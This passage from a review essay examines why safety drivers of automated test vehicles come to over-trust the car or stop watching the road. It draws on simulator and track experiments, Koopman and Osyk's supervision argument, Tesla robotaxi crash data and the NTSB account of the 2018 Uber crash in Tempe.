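In the same experiment, a collision ended the drive and displayed a message on the screen. A trainee who sees this a few times may learn that waiting to see what the car does has little consequence. On the road, the safety driver would need to intervene while the outcome was still uncertain, and a habit of waiting could use up the time available to act.

Researchers often mention the lack of danger as a weakness of their simulator experiments. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) notes that its desktop simulator may not reproduce how risky real driving feels. Patel and colleagues point out that people in their stationary simulator could not feel the car move. A safety driver may feel late braking before they judge the distance by eye, and training in a stationary simulator gives no practice at this.

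These warnings are about whether people behave naturally in a simulator, and they don't show that people bring careless habits back from one. One of the Chinese drivers was scared to get into his car at first, and a recruit who takes chances in a simulator may likewise become cautious once there are real pedestrians in front of the car, though that caution may not last.

### Confidence that grows faster than skill

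Practice can increase people's trust in automation without improving how well they steer after taking over. In Ebnali and colleagues' experiment, two groups practised with a headset, one using a steering wheel and pedals and the other using a game controller. Both groups trusted the automation more at first than the untrained group did, and both took over quickly. But only the group that had used a wheel and pedals kept the car steadier in its lane over the following mile. The game-controller group steered no better than people with no practice.

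Forty-three per cent of people who trained with the more realistic controls reported moderate or severe disorientation, compared with 19 per cent of those who used the game controller.

In *Fully Automated Driving* (2016), Payre, Cestac and Delhomme had 69 drivers practise in a simulated fully automated car. Half received simple practice and half received more elaborate practice. In the simple practice group, drivers who trusted the car more took longer to recover control in an emergency. The researchers found no such correlation in the elaborate practice group, and concluded that drivers should learn how the system works.

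This is the most direct experimental support for the idea that poor practice leaves people exposed to the effects of over-trust, but it is weak. With about 35 people in each group, a correlation could by chance be significant in one group and not the other. The result also does not show that simple practice raised anyone's trust, because some participants may have already trusted the car before they practised and reacted slowly for that reason.

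Drivers can also react slowly because they are doing something else. *Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery* therefore varied both the training and whether its 113 non-professional drivers had a task to do in the car.

More simulator practice does not necessarily make up for a brief explanation of a system's limits. Shivankar (2021), in *Automated Lane Keep assist System*, gave one group a brief description of a Level 3 system's limits and another a detailed explanation with videos. Both groups then took three simulated drives. The second group scored 5.5 per cent higher on a test of their mental models just after training and 6.5 per cent higher after the last drive. In Ebnali's experiment, by contrast, differences in takeover time had largely disappeared by the last drive. People seem to learn the physical response quickly through repetition, but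 they may not learn what the system cannot do that way.

### Failures that come too often

A simulator can also make a car look much worse than it is. Sessions are short, so instructors and researchers put the failures close together. In Correa-Jullian and colleagues' study, the car failed once in each five-minute drive. At that rate, a safety driver would see 72 failures in six hours at the wheel.

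Participants responded to 12 statements about automated driving before and after the session. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74 to 28 per cent, and the share who thought the automation was safer than manual driving fell from 58 to 24 per cent. They also became much less inclined to say they could confidently do other things instead of watching the road. Nobody took the same drives in a car that worked properly, so the simulator itself may account for some of the change.

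In Ebnali and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the untrained group's average trust rose from 3.7 after the first part of the test to 5.2 after the third, even though the car repeatedly handed back control. The difference is probably due to how the cars behaved. Ebnali's car detected each problem and gave people time to deal with it, so they could regard a takeover request as a sign that the system was working. Correa-Jullian's car drove dangerously, and half the time it gave no sign that anything was wrong. Adding more takeovers to a course will not necessarily make trainees more wary if the car always detects its limits and gives them time to respond.

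Recruits who train with frequent, unannounced failures will probably start work alert. After a few weeks in which the real car makes no serious mistake, they may decide that the course exaggerated the danger. The training would then have made them cautious for a while without changing how closely they watch in the long run.

It is unclear how quickly this happens. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a system with the help of an automated aid that identified faults. They varied how long people worked with the aid before it failed, and whether people had already seen it fail. Failures affected trust and complacency more strongly than correct advice did. A few failures may therefore outweigh many successes, which is a good reason to include them in training, but their effect may not last through months of successes. In the video experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, trust ratings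 roughly doubled between the end of a run of ten failures and the next video. Correa-Jullian and colleagues asked their final questions within the same 90-minute session, so their results cannot show how long the loss of trust lasted.

The right number of failures in training also depends on the vehicle. Some of the bus operators in Oxfordshire took over every few minutes, so a failure in every five-minute drive would have been realistic for them. That rate would be unrealistically high for the safety driver of a robotaxi that is almost ready to run without one.

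### From the simulator to the road

Sportillo and colleagues used a video in the car, a virtual-reality simulator or augmented reality, which overlays images on the real cockpit, to train 60 people who had never used an automated car. Each person then travelled about 25 kilometres along a public freeway in what they thought was a Level 3 car. A man in the passenger seat was actually driving it with controls hidden behind a panel. All 60 said afterwards that they had believed the car was driving itself.

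Everyone took over in time when the car signalled them to. With only ten seconds' notice, people from the simulator group responded in about 2.1 seconds and the other two groups in about 3.1. So part of what people practise in a simulator carries over to the road. The researchers could not tell whether the faster responses came from using the headset or from having rehearsed a takeover.

Trust in the car and willingness to do other things during the drive also rose in all three groups, so a simulator is not the only preparation that can precede growing trust. After the drive, 63 per cent of participants said they had needed no further training. They had just travelled 25 kilometres in a car that drove almost perfectly because a person was driving it. An uneventful real drive can evidently raise confidence, as an overly favourable simulation does.

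In *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, Merriman, Revell and Plant taught drivers when it was safe to switch the automation on. In a simulator, the 15 people who took their course made better decisions than 15 with no training. They did about as well as 15 who had read a manual, but with less effort. Merriman and colleagues note that drivers on a real road have less time to decide and face more serious consequences, and that such training also needs testing there. *Driver training for automated vehicle technology* describes a project on Level 2 systems that tested training in a simulator and then, in a separate study, on a closed track.

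### Trust, takeover skill and watching

These experiments measure different things. Trust ratings record what people say they expect of the car. Takeover skill is how quickly and safely they respond once they know they must. Sustained monitoring is watching the road without being prompted. The experiments cover monitoring least, although a safety driver's over-reliance appears mainly as a failure to monitor.

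| Experiment | Trust | Takeover skill | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebnali and colleagues | Higher at first after headset practice; no difference by the end | Faster at first after training; steadier steering only after practice with a wheel | Not tested; participants had to watch a nature series |
| Qiao and colleagues | Perceived risk fell | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sportillo and colleagues, on the road | Rose in all groups | Simulator group fastest when notice was short | Not required; participants could watch films or use their phones |
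| Correa-Jullian and colleagues | Fell after failures; lower without warnings | Not reported | Not reported |

A training course can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. A driver might leave a simulator able to brake half a second sooner, but look at the road so much less often that they brake later overall. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gives attention a central role in complacency. A company that tests only trust and reaction time would miss this drop in attention.

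Sportillo's earlier simulator study is one of the few to compare how people behaved between takeovers. Participants trained with a manual, a conventional simulator or a headset simulator, then took a test drive with a tablet for watching films or playing games. The researchers scored how absorbed they were in the tablet. During the first automated stretch, both simulator groups were more absorbed than the manual group. They also took over faster, responding to the first request in under 4 seconds on average, compared with more than 7 for the manual group.

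Simulator practice would produce this pattern if it made people both quicker and less watchful, but the difference in where they looked was small. The manual group spent 25 per cent of the first stretch looking at the road, compared with 21 and 22 per cent for the simulator groups. By the third stretch, all three groups were at 15 or 16 per cent. The manual group was also experiencing automated driving for the first time, so they may just have needed a few minutes to get used to it. Most importantly, these people had permission to look away from the road, which is appropriate in a Level 3 car but would be misconduct in a safety driver.

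### Evidence about professional safety drivers

No published study appears to have measured whether simulator training causes over-reliance in professional safety drivers. The claim that it can do so rests on hazard analysis, which shows how it could happen, and on studies of other drivers, which support some of the steps. People's sense of risk falls after they watch a simulated car perform well, and they trust a failing car more when it warns them. It is still an inference that these attitudes would lead a safety driver to stop watching a real road.

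The two detailed accounts of how safety drivers train describe practice on tracks and public roads, so they don't show whether simulator training produces over-reliance. The Chinese and British drivers may have over-trusted their vehicles at times, but they did not attribute any over-trust to a simulator that made the automation look more capable than it was.

Professionals may also resist the effect better than the volunteers in these experiments. Correa-Jullian and colleagues consider everyday users more prone to mismatched expectations than trained safety drivers. Recruits who know that their job exists because the car makes mistakes have a reason to doubt a simulation in which it makes none. But they may give more weight to a simulator that their employer presents as a copy of the test car than volunteers give to an hour in a laboratory.

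Aviation has used simulators for much longer, and pilots resemble safety drivers more than car owners do, but neither of the following examples shows that simulator training makes pilots monitor their automation less. The pilots in Graz who broke their simulator's pedals were adapting to a missing movement rather than over-trusting the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advice that pilots fly manually as often as possible, which inspired *Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery*, is meant to maintain their skill.

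## Why drivers who know the limits also stop watching

Telling drivers what the car cannot do should prevent most missed interventions if drivers miss them mainly because they don't know those limits. Researchers at Volvo Cars tried this on a closed track, with real cars and objects that drivers could hit.

### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom were test drivers or worked on automation. Each sat at the wheel of an XC90 that steered itself and kept its distance behind another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved to avoid either a full garbage bag or a balloon model of a stationary car in the lane, leaving the participant about three seconds to steer or brake.

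All participants knew that they had to supervise the car and could override it at any time. The experiments differed in what else participants learned and whether the car reminded them to pay attention.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| What they were told | The car was designed to drive the whole route by itself | A two-page manual covered the car's limitations and the driver's responsibility | A half-hour lesson with videos explained, among other things, that the car did not detect objects on the road |
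| Reminders | None | To look at the road | To look at the road; for half the group, also to hold the wheel |
| Did the car brake for the obstacle? | Yes | No | No |
| Participants who hit it | None | 5 | 16 |

In the first experiment, all 30 participants looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 looked away for more than eight seconds. The longest glance, at the centre of the steering wheel, lasted 39.6 seconds. One participant was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only six steered around it. Another 16 neither intervened nor felt any impulse to, and the reason they gave most often was that they trusted the car.

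With the reminders, drivers kept their eyes on the road considerably more. In the second experiment, a researcher in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered a warning after any glance away of more than 3.4 seconds, or when the driver had been looking away too much. Nobody looked away for longer than eight seconds. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, participants in the second and third experiments had their eyes on the road 93 per cent of the time on average, compared with 76 per cent in the first.

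Even so, 21 of the 76 people (28 per cent) in those two experiments hit the obstacle. The detailed lesson was not clearly better than the manual, with crash rates of 27 and 31 per cent respectively. Reminders to hold the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 people with reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without them.

According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but waited because they expected the car to deal with it. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. The researchers suggest that trust built over half an hour of nearly perfect driving may override what people learned in a classroom.

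Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, timed the reactions of these 76 drivers from video. Drivers who crashed generally reacted later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a separate analysis in which 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although they had been told otherwise.

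### Hearing about a limit and believing it

These results suggest that a lesson is not enough. Beliefs still seem to matter, because most of the drivers who crashed had a false belief at the critical moment. A driver might correctly answer a supervisor's question about road debris before a shift and, half an hour later, still expect the car to steer around a bag.

Some of the instruction was also unclear. One participant who had read the manual said he would have steered if he had known that the car did not avoid such things. The manual had explained that the car had limitations and that the driver was responsible, but he did not take this to mean that he should act on his own. The lesson in the third experiment was explicit about objects on the road, so the 16 people who crashed there did not have this excuse.

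Seeing the car make a mistake did not reliably make people more careful. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 participants did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that people may have regained their trust within 15 minutes, or that experience of one kind of error may not prepare them for another. Both possibilities matter for safety drivers, who see more errors than most people but not necessarily the kind that leads to a crash.

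The experiments cannot show how much the instruction helped. The people told least were in the car that braked by itself, so no uninstructed group had to avoid the obstacle without the car's help. More than 28 per cent might have crashed without any instruction. The experiments could also have missed a moderate difference between the manual and the lesson, because each condition had 15 or 16 people.

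Participants rated their trust after the obstacle, which weakens the evidence for a link between trust and crashing. Someone who has just driven into a garbage bag may say they trusted the car to justify not intervening. Participants also knew they were in an experiment with a backup safety driver on board, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. A safety driver in a city has no backup and could hit a person.

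Inattention also played some part. The study is best known for people who crashed with their eyes on the obstacle, and all five who hit the bag in the second experiment watched the road throughout the last five seconds. But in the third, about six of the 16 who crashed looked away at some point in that time, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash. Pipkorn and colleagues cite another analysis, covering the half hour before the obstacle, in which 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Many of these drivers may have expected too much of the car and also watched the road too little.

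### Car owners who know better

Owners can also misuse a system whose limits they understand. For *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'*, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024) interviewed 103 users of partially automated cars about Tesla's Autopilot and its Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. Tesla had emailed FSD Beta users before their first drive, warning that the software might do the wrong thing at the worst time and telling them not to become complacent. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker conclude that a correct mental model of the system's capabilities and limitations did not guarantee proper use.

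The driver quoted in the title adds that he uses Autopilot "too liberally". He already knows that he trusts the car too much, so a lesson about its limits would tell him little new. His remark is closer to the action error described earlier, in which someone knowingly picks the worse option. But the researchers recruited people through social media groups and personal referrals and relied on self-reports, so the interviews cannot show how common this is.

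Banks, Eriksson and colleagues found similar behaviour on public roads. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, they analysed video of 12 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about 40 minutes. The researchers had reminded the drivers that they were responsible for safety whether or not the automation was on. All but one took their hands off the wheel for at least a minute. One drove hands-free for 77 seconds, through a visual and then an audible warning, until the safety driver in the passenger seat told him to take hold of the wheel. Two people deliberately tested what the system could do.

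Banks and colleagues interpret this behaviour as complacency and over-trust. Some of it may have been neither, because a driver can let go of the wheel and still watch the road. The driver who went 77 seconds without touching the wheel seemed to be looking outside the car, which may explain why they missed the message on the dashboard.

Drivers who know about a fault may also be unable to respond fast enough. In the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 25 of 32 people failed to override a car that braked for no reason. Sixteen of the 32 had received the kind of information found in owner's manuals, so at least nine of the informed group failed. In another scenario, the car reached its limits in a bend, and none of the 32 kept it out of the oncoming lane. Getting their hands back to the wheel added to their reaction time. More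 knowledge would not have shortened that movement, though it might have persuaded some of them to keep their hands on the wheel.

### Why attention declines

Drivers who don't expect the car to handle everything can also stop watching properly. This can result from vigilance decrement or automation complacency. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but they have different causes.

The longer people watch for rare events, the fewer they detect and the later they detect them. This vigilance decrement happens even without automation, for example when someone watches a radar screen for an hour. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) describes how partial automation creates the conditions for it on highways, where the surroundings are monotonous and the driver has so little to do that they slip into cognitive underload.

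In a 2018 driving simulator study by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, participants sat in an automated car and watched for other vehicles that posed a hazard. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly. They knew what to look for and that finding it was their job, so ignorance of the task does not explain the decline.

Automation complacency comes from the automation's past performance. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people carry out several flight tasks in a simulator while automation monitored the engine gauges. The participants had to catch any faults the automation missed. They caught fewer when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it kept switching between high and low. When checking the gauges was their only task, they caught the missed faults well under both conditions.

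The clearest difference between the two mechanisms is that complacency appeared when people had other work and the automation seemed safe to neglect, whereas a vigilance decrement appears when watching is the only work. A company that relieves its safety drivers of note-taking and data recording therefore removes one cause of neglect but makes their job more monotonous.

Vigilance decrement and complacency also develop over different timescales. A driver on the first day with a prototype they distrust may show a vigilance decrement by the end of a long shift. Someone who has supervised the same car for six months may be complacent within a minute of setting off. A break should help the first driver but would do little for the second, because the car would still have the same good record.

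Knowing the system's limits helps prevent complacency more than lapses in vigilance. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* distinguishes drivers who stop watching the road to do something else, such as use a phone, from drivers whose minds wander unintentionally. A driver who knows that the car misses some pedestrians has a reason not to pick up the phone, but this knowledge cannot stop the driver's mind from starting to wander unnoticed.

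Accurate knowledge can even encourage complacency. Unlike Ben in the earlier example, a driver who correctly believes that the car fails once in several thousand miles has not miscounted anything. But this driver also knows that the next minute will almost certainly be uneventful, and that looking away will nearly always be harmless.

### Keeping hands on the task

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) examine whether drivers who share the steering with the automation respond better to silent failures than drivers who only step in when needed. They told 24 participants that the automation was still in development, might falsely detect objects, and could cause a collision unless the driver intervened. The participants then overtook slower traffic in a simulator, on a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h.

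Each person made eight automated drives of just under two minutes. In every drive, the car began to steer into the path of a motorcyclist without warning. In four of the drives, the person and the automation steered together, and each could detect the other's input through the wheel. In the other four, the automation steered alone until the person turned the wheel firmly enough to take over.

People reacted significantly faster when they shared the steering, and the car stayed further from a collision. This is probably because a person who is already holding and correcting the wheel has less to do when something goes wrong. Holding the wheel made no difference in the Volvo experiments, but drivers there only had to rest their hands on it while the car steered.

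A simulator study by Navarro and others, described in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, supports the view that watching the road is not enough to prepare a driver to take over. People looked further ahead when the car steered for them, but were less stable when they took the wheel to avoid an obstacle. One explanation is that drivers use their gaze to guide their hands when they steer, and automation breaks this link.

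George and colleagues also found, without having predicted it, that people tended to feel more in control during the drives in which they reacted later. A safety driver's feeling of control may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly they would catch an error.

The experiment was not designed to study boredom or complacency. It cannot show that drivers who know the limits stay alert, because every drive included a failure and participants had little time to get used to a car that worked. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that people who meet the same few failures repeatedly may become practised at handling those particular failures. George and colleagues recruited students and researchers from one university and regard their results as preliminary. Shared steering also has a drawback in test driving, because the engineers would no longer see what the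 software does by itself.

### When failures become rarer

Complacency and vigilance decrements both suggest that supervision should get worse as a test car gets better. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built this into an argument about the safety of test programmes. They treat the car and its safety driver as a single system, whose safety depends on how often the car fails and how often the driver fails to put it right:

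mishap rate = failure rate × probability that the driver misses a failure

"Misses" here includes responding too late and responding wrongly. If the probability were fixed, every improvement in the software would make testing safer. Koopman and Osyk argue that it rises as failures become rarer, and they distinguish five regions:

1. The car fails dangerously every few seconds. The driver should stop the test, and such a car should not be on a public road.
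2. The car fails fairly often but works most of the time. The driver expects another failure soon and is likely to stay attentive. The main risks are that the driver responds badly or eventually gets tired.
3. The car fails infrequently. The driver may lose focus, yet failures are still common enough to be dangerous. Koopman calls this the "valley of degraded supervision".
4. The car fails very infrequently and detects most of its own failures in time to alert the driver. Even a fairly disengaged driver may cope.
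5. The car essentially never fails. The driver is there in case this expectation turns out to be wrong.

An invented example shows how the third region can be the most dangerous. Suppose a developer tests the same car at three stages of development, and every missed failure causes a mishap.

| Stage | Failures per 1,000 miles | Failures the driver misses | Mishaps per 1,000 miles | Miles per mishap |
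|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Middle | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| Late | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 | 20,000 |

Between the early and middle stages, the software comes to fail one-tenth as often, but the driver becomes 50 times more likely to miss each failure, so there are five times as many mishaps. Testing gets more dangerous whenever the probability of a miss grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. For the middle stage to be as safe as the early one, the driver could miss no more than 1 per cent of failures.

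In the middle stage, the driver still catches 95 per cent of failures and prevents 9.5 mishaps every 1,000 miles, so a supervisor looking at the driver's record would see mostly successful takeovers. By the late stage, the driver misses half of all failures, but failures are so rare that the car is safer than before. Even a driver who slept through the entire late stage would have only 0.1 mishaps per 1,000 miles, the same as a very attentive driver in the early stage.

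A company might relax its supervision as the software improves, for instance by cutting the number of people in the car from two to one. Koopman and Osyk's argument implies that doing this between the second region and the third would remove safeguards when they are most needed. Koopman recommends that companies revisit their safety case and make supervision stricter as the failure rate falls.

The shape of the curve is uncertain. Koopman and Osyk illustrate it with hypothetical data, and nobody has published safety drivers' miss rates at successive stages of a real car's development. Its general direction has more support. Victor and colleagues cite a review by Onnasch and others, which covered 18 studies, mostly from fields outside driving. In those studies, more automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from failures. However,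 the studies compared how much of the work was automated, not how often the automation failed.

The formula also does not depend on why drivers miss more failures. Ana and Ben watched less when they estimated that failures were rare. Tired drivers detect fewer failures, and drivers who rarely take over may get out of practice. Any of these could produce the valley. The formula is therefore a reason to worry about well-trained drivers as well as ignorant ones, but it is not evidence about which problem is larger.

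### Drivers who say that supervising is harder than driving

Chu and colleagues interviewed Chinese safety drivers, and nearly all of them said that supervising the car required more attention than driving it. This can be true even if safety drivers also get bored and drift off.

The people in Greenlee's simulator described monitoring as demanding and stressful, even though they became worse at it. Watching for something that rarely happens takes continuous effort, and little on the road helps drivers sustain it. Drivers who say the job takes more attention may be describing their effort accurately, but that effort may still not be enough.

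The drivers may also have worked at a stage when the car kept them busy. Their short stints in unfinished cars on city streets resemble Koopman and Osyk's second region. The operators of the Oxfordshire minibus also reported no boredom, and they took over every few minutes. The same people might describe the work differently after a year in a car where they had to take over only once a month.

Drivers can only report lapses they notice. A driver whose mind wanders for ten seconds on an empty street, and who then looks up to find the car still in its lane, may remember watching the whole street. Interviews would then undercount lapses even if drivers were willing to admit their mistakes to a researcher.

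Finally, a driver may watch closely and still intervene late. Most of Victor's participants kept their eyes on the road once they had reminders, and some could truthfully have said they were paying attention when they hit the bag. An interviewer who asked about attention would not discover their mistake, which was to wait for the car to act.

To settle this question, a company would have to record where its safety drivers look during many shifts, in cars that fail at different rates, and compare the recordings with what the drivers say. It would also have to stage some failures to find the drivers who watch but wait for the car to act.

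### Tesla's robotaxis and their safety monitors

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees it calls safety monitors on board, and began removing them on 22 January 2026. Companies must report crashes of such vehicles to NHTSA, so there is a public record of crashes in the monitored cars, but it may not show how well supervision works.

Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter article from late November, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data from July 2025 to September 2026. Nineteen happened with a safety monitor in the car, two of which injured someone, and 24 happened without one. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, the median speed just before the crashes in the record was 1 mph, and none happened on a highway. The highest speed was 29 mph,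 according to an analysis by the website Electrek, cited in UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*.

Early reports focused on the crash rate. Fortune (2026) put it at about one crash per 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, compared a similar figure with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one per 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. The comparison disadvantages Tesla, because few people would call the police, or perhaps tell anyone, after touching a kerb at 1 mph.

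The lower crash rate of Tesla's driverless cars does not mean that monitors were useless or made things worse. Motorhead reports nearly 2 million driverless miles up to the end of September, or roughly one crash per 80,000 miles, which is a better rate than the early cars had with a person on board. But the driverless cars ran later, probably with newer software, and Tesla would have removed monitors first where it expected the fewest problems. Outsiders also cannot calculate an up-to-date rate for the monitored cars, because Tesla's published total of driverless miles leaves out miles with monitors.

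### Why crash reports cannot reveal over-trust

A crash report can give the place, the speed, what the car hit, the damage and whether the automation was on. To judge whether over-trust played a part, an investigator would also need to know where the monitor was looking, when they noticed the danger, what they thought the car would do, and what Tesla had taught them about the car's limits. The published data do not include this information. Jacobs noted that outsiders could not distinguish software faults from late human intervention.

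A monitor could not have prevented some of the crashes. A robotaxi waiting in traffic, for example, cannot avoid a pickup truck that hits it from behind. Motorhead also identified five crashes in which a remote operator, not the automation, was steering the car, although Tesla had reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. Two of them happened with a safety monitor in the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* describes one of the two, from July 2025. The monitor could not get the car to move, so a remote operator took over, drove it onto a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Any over-trust by the monitor in that crash would have been in the remote operator rather than the automation.

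Sources disagree about where the monitors sat. Jacobs puts them in the front passenger seat, but Engadget puts them behind the wheel in the two remote-driving crashes. Someone in the passenger seat cannot easily reach the pedals, so a late response from there may be unrelated to trust. Sources also disagree about whether a monitor was on board in August 2026, when a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, drove into a flooded pothole at 5 mph. AutoGuide mentions a safety monitor, but UA.News counts the crash among the driverless ones.

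Tesla also tests Cybercabs that have steering wheels and human drivers, whose job is closer to that of the safety drivers interviewed in this field's research. NHTSA's data include four crashes of these cars, all in September 2026 with driver assistance on. One happened at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia, and two others caused minor injuries. These would be the most useful cases for studying supervision, but Tesla withheld their written descriptions as confidential business information, so the public cannot tell whether the drivers could have prevented any of the crashes.

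Even if Tesla published everything about its crashes, that would not show how well its monitors supervise. Koopman and Osyk's formula measures the quality of supervision by the share of failures that the driver misses. NHTSA's crash data leaves out failures where the monitor braked in time, so 19 crashes could be 19 misses out of 20 failures or out of 20,000. Only Tesla could supply the number of successful takeovers, and someone would still have to decide which of them had prevented a crash.

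Investigators can learn more than the crash data shows when they have access to the driver and the vehicle's recordings. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* notes that investigations of crashes with Level 2 systems have identified drivers' over-reliance as a contributing factor. The most thoroughly documented case involving a safety driver in a prototype is still the Uber crash in Tempe, where investigators could examine both what the operator was looking at and what she knew about the car.

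## The 2018 Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system (ADS) developed and installed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving the car. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, spent most of the last six seconds before the impact looking down.

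The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor data, its cameras and records from Vasquez's phone, and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The events closely match the earlier example of a pedestrian crossing midblock, in which a false belief about the car leads the driver to watch less. In Tempe, however, the NTSB ruled out the driver's knowledge of the system as a factor.

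### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead, and the ADS classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the ADS predicts will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object, and the predicted path between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
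| 2.6 | The ADS classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The ADS classifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The ADS classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. It can no longer steer around her, and it suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the ADS plans a gradual slowdown |
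| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches off the ADS |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The car had slowed slightly from 45 mph, but only because it was about to turn right at the next junction. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The ADS predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. When the classification changed, the ADS discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

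Uber had also not programmed the ADS to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The ADS could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

The NTSB investigation's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains the suppressed braking. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required the car to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared or to increase its braking very suddenly. In an emergency, the ADS held back its brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the ADS applied it. If not, the ADS sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed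 it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The one-second delay may have mattered less than it seems. Uber limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the ADS needed 1.4 seconds to reach its own maximum braking. A simple calculation suggests that if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. The larger problem was that the ADS took more than four seconds to detect the danger to her.

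The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever the ADS was on. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of her movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

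An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash too. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. She becomes visible in the dashcam video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much further than the video shows.

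### Vasquez's training and conduct

Uber hired Vasquez in June 2017. Its training lasted at least three weeks, in a classroom, on a closed track and on public roads. On the track, trainees encountered motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. They also learned how to operate the ADS, what its limitations were, and how to sit with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They had to pass a written test and a driving test, and then an experienced driver coached them on the road.

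According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Vasquez had driven test cars for 234 hours, including 152 in automated mode. She had completed the 11.2-mile test loop 73 times. Uber had never disciplined her, and it gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

She also knew she was not allowed to use a phone at the wheel. Her instructors had covered the ban in the first week, she had signed a form agreeing to follow the company's driving policies, and posters near the drivers' lounge repeated the rule.

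On the night of the crash, Vasquez put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before she set off. Her account streamed a television show from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m., which ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* identifies as the talent contest *The Voice*. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads before the crash, she looked towards the bottom of the console for nearly 11 minutes, or 34 per cent of the time. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the previous lap, along the same stretch of road where the crash happened. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

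Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records show that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes.

The stream started about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so Vasquez had apparently decided to watch the show before the drive could have bored her. A vigilance decrement during that drive is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation. Her behaviour looks more like an action error, in which a person knowingly chooses the worse option.

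### Why NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge

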